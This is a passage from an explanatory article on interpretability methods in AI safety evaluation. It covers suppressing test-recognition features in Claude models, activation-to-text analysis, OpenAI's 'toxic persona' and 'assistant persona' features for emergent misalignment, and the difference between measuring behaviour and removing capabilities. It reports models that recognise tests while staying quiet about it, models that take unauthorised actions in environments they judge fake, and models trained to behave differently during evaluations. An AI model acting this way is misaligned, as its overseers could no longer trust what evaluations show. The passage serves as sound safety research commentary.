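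The controls could also be more similar to the chosen features than random features are. In Sonnet 4.5, the feature for refusals and cautious language ranked second on the same list as the feature for fake or suspicious content. If suppressing the refusal feature had increased misbehaviour just as much, the effect would not be specific to test recognition. The random SAE features matched the chosen SAE features in length, but they were a weaker control for the contrast vectors, whose lengths varied and did not match.

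Researchers can also test the method on models whose behaviour they already know. Hua, whose prompts Anthropic used to build some of its vectors, describes training models to act differently during evaluations. If suppression during an evaluation made such a model behave as it does elsewhere, that would support using the method on models whose behaviour outside evaluations is unknown.

### Reading test recognition without suppressing it

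Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes an analysis that used a tool to translate activations into words. The researchers looked for places where the translation differed from what the model wrote, and did not suppress anything.

In some transcripts, the translations suggested that the model recognised a test, said nothing about it and behaved well. In others, they suggested that it considered the environment fake but still took an unauthorised action. Recognising a test might therefore restrain the model in some situations and make it less careful in others. If so, suppressing recognition would increase misbehaviour in some scenarios and reduce it in others, and an average across scenarios could hide both effects.

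These examples don't show how common either pattern is, because most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model and the researchers examined ones that monitoring had flagged as concerning. Without an intervention, they also can't show that recognising the test caused the behaviour.

### OpenAI's persona features

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after narrow training. For example, a model trained to write insecure code or give bad health advice may start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Wang and colleagues (2026) used an SAE to look for features in the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4o that could explain this. OpenAI first released their study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, in 2025.

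Dupre la Tour and Mossing summarise the search in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025). The researchers first compared the model before and after the harmful training and shortlisted the features whose activations differed most. They then steered these features to see which affected the model's behaviour.

Several of these features seemed to represent misaligned personas. One, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", had the strongest control over emergent misalignment. It was active in every misaligned model they examined, and its activity could predict whether a model would misbehave.

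The shortlist alone couldn't show why the models misbehaved. Training a model to give harmful answers will probably increase the activity of features for harmful text, even if those features only respond to words the model has already written.

Steering gives stronger evidence, but amplifying a direction that promotes toxic language could make almost any model write toxic answers, regardless of what the narrow training did. Suppressing that direction in a misaligned model is more informative, though it could still work by cancelling harmful content that other parts of the model produced, much as a strong clamp can cancel information carried by other features.

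The shortlist could also miss important features. Training changes the model's weights, so a feature could fire as often as before but affect later layers differently. Comparing activations would not detect that change. Dupre la Tour and Mossing then use attribution, which depends less on whether a feature's activation has changed.

OpenAI's follow-up study, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined features whose activity was lower in misaligned models than in control models. Controls are a better baseline than the original model alone if they had similar training on harmless data. The feature whose activity fell most was associated with explanatory text. Steering with it also reduced misalignment more than steering with any other feature, bringing the misalignment score below 1%.

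In this case, the feature with the strongest association also had the strongest effect. But other features that OpenAI linked to the helpful-assistant persona ranked 135th, 505th and 950th by how much their activity had fallen, so a list of the top 50 would have excluded them.

OpenAI interprets the top feature as part of an "assistant persona" that the harmful training weakened. A simpler possibility is that amplifying a feature for explanations makes almost any answer more neutral and informative, which would lower the misalignment score whether or not the feature caused the problem. Researchers could test this by amplifying other features for neutral writing, such as encyclopedia articles or technical manuals.

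The follow-up supports the idea that persona features affect behaviour, but it isn't an independent replication because it also came from OpenAI and used the same general approach. Wang and colleagues found that training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples, instead of steering it, also restored good behaviour.

### Measuring a model and removing a capability

In the experiments on test recognition, Anthropic changed the model only during the test, so mistakes would affect the company's estimate of its behavior but not the released model. Removing a capability changes the released model, so any mistakes affect its users.

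To measure misbehaviour in real use, developers mainly need the suppressed model to behave as the ordinary model would if it didn't recognise the test. The measured rate may be too low if suppression is incomplete, or too high if suppression also disrupts other restraints. It is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate in real use.

An imprecise experiment can still serve as a warning. If suppressing test recognition makes a model misbehave in 8% of scenarios, its developer has good reason to build more realistic tests, even without knowing exactly what the suppression changed. Finding no misbehaviour is harder to interpret, because the developer also has to show that the model no longer recognised the test.

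The same 8% would be a poor result for removal. If suppressing features for hazardous biology changed only 8% of the model's dangerous answers, most of the capability would remain. Removal also has to work on new kinds of questions, withstand deliberate attempts to recover the knowledge and leave related abilities intact. A test with 100 questions can't show that removal succeeded, because even if the model gave no dangerous answers, the true rate could be as high as about 3% (the usual 95% confidence limit). Over a million similar requests, that would be about 30,000 dangerous answers.

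Steering in a released model falls between these two cases, because the developer can switch it off but it affects users until then. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a newsletter post that quotes Anthropic's system card, the company planned to limit Claude Fable 5's help with developing frontier AI models partly through steering vectors, without telling the user. After strong criticism, it reversed the plan within 48 hours. Hidden steering would have made side effects harder for users to notice and report.

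For hazardous biology, Anthropic limits access to the capability and leaves the knowledge in the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has stricter safeguards. Separate classifiers check for dangerous requests and can block the conversation or pass it to a less capable model. Approved life scientists can use Mythos 5.1 with looser safeguards, which would be much less useful to them if Anthropic had removed the knowledge from the weights.
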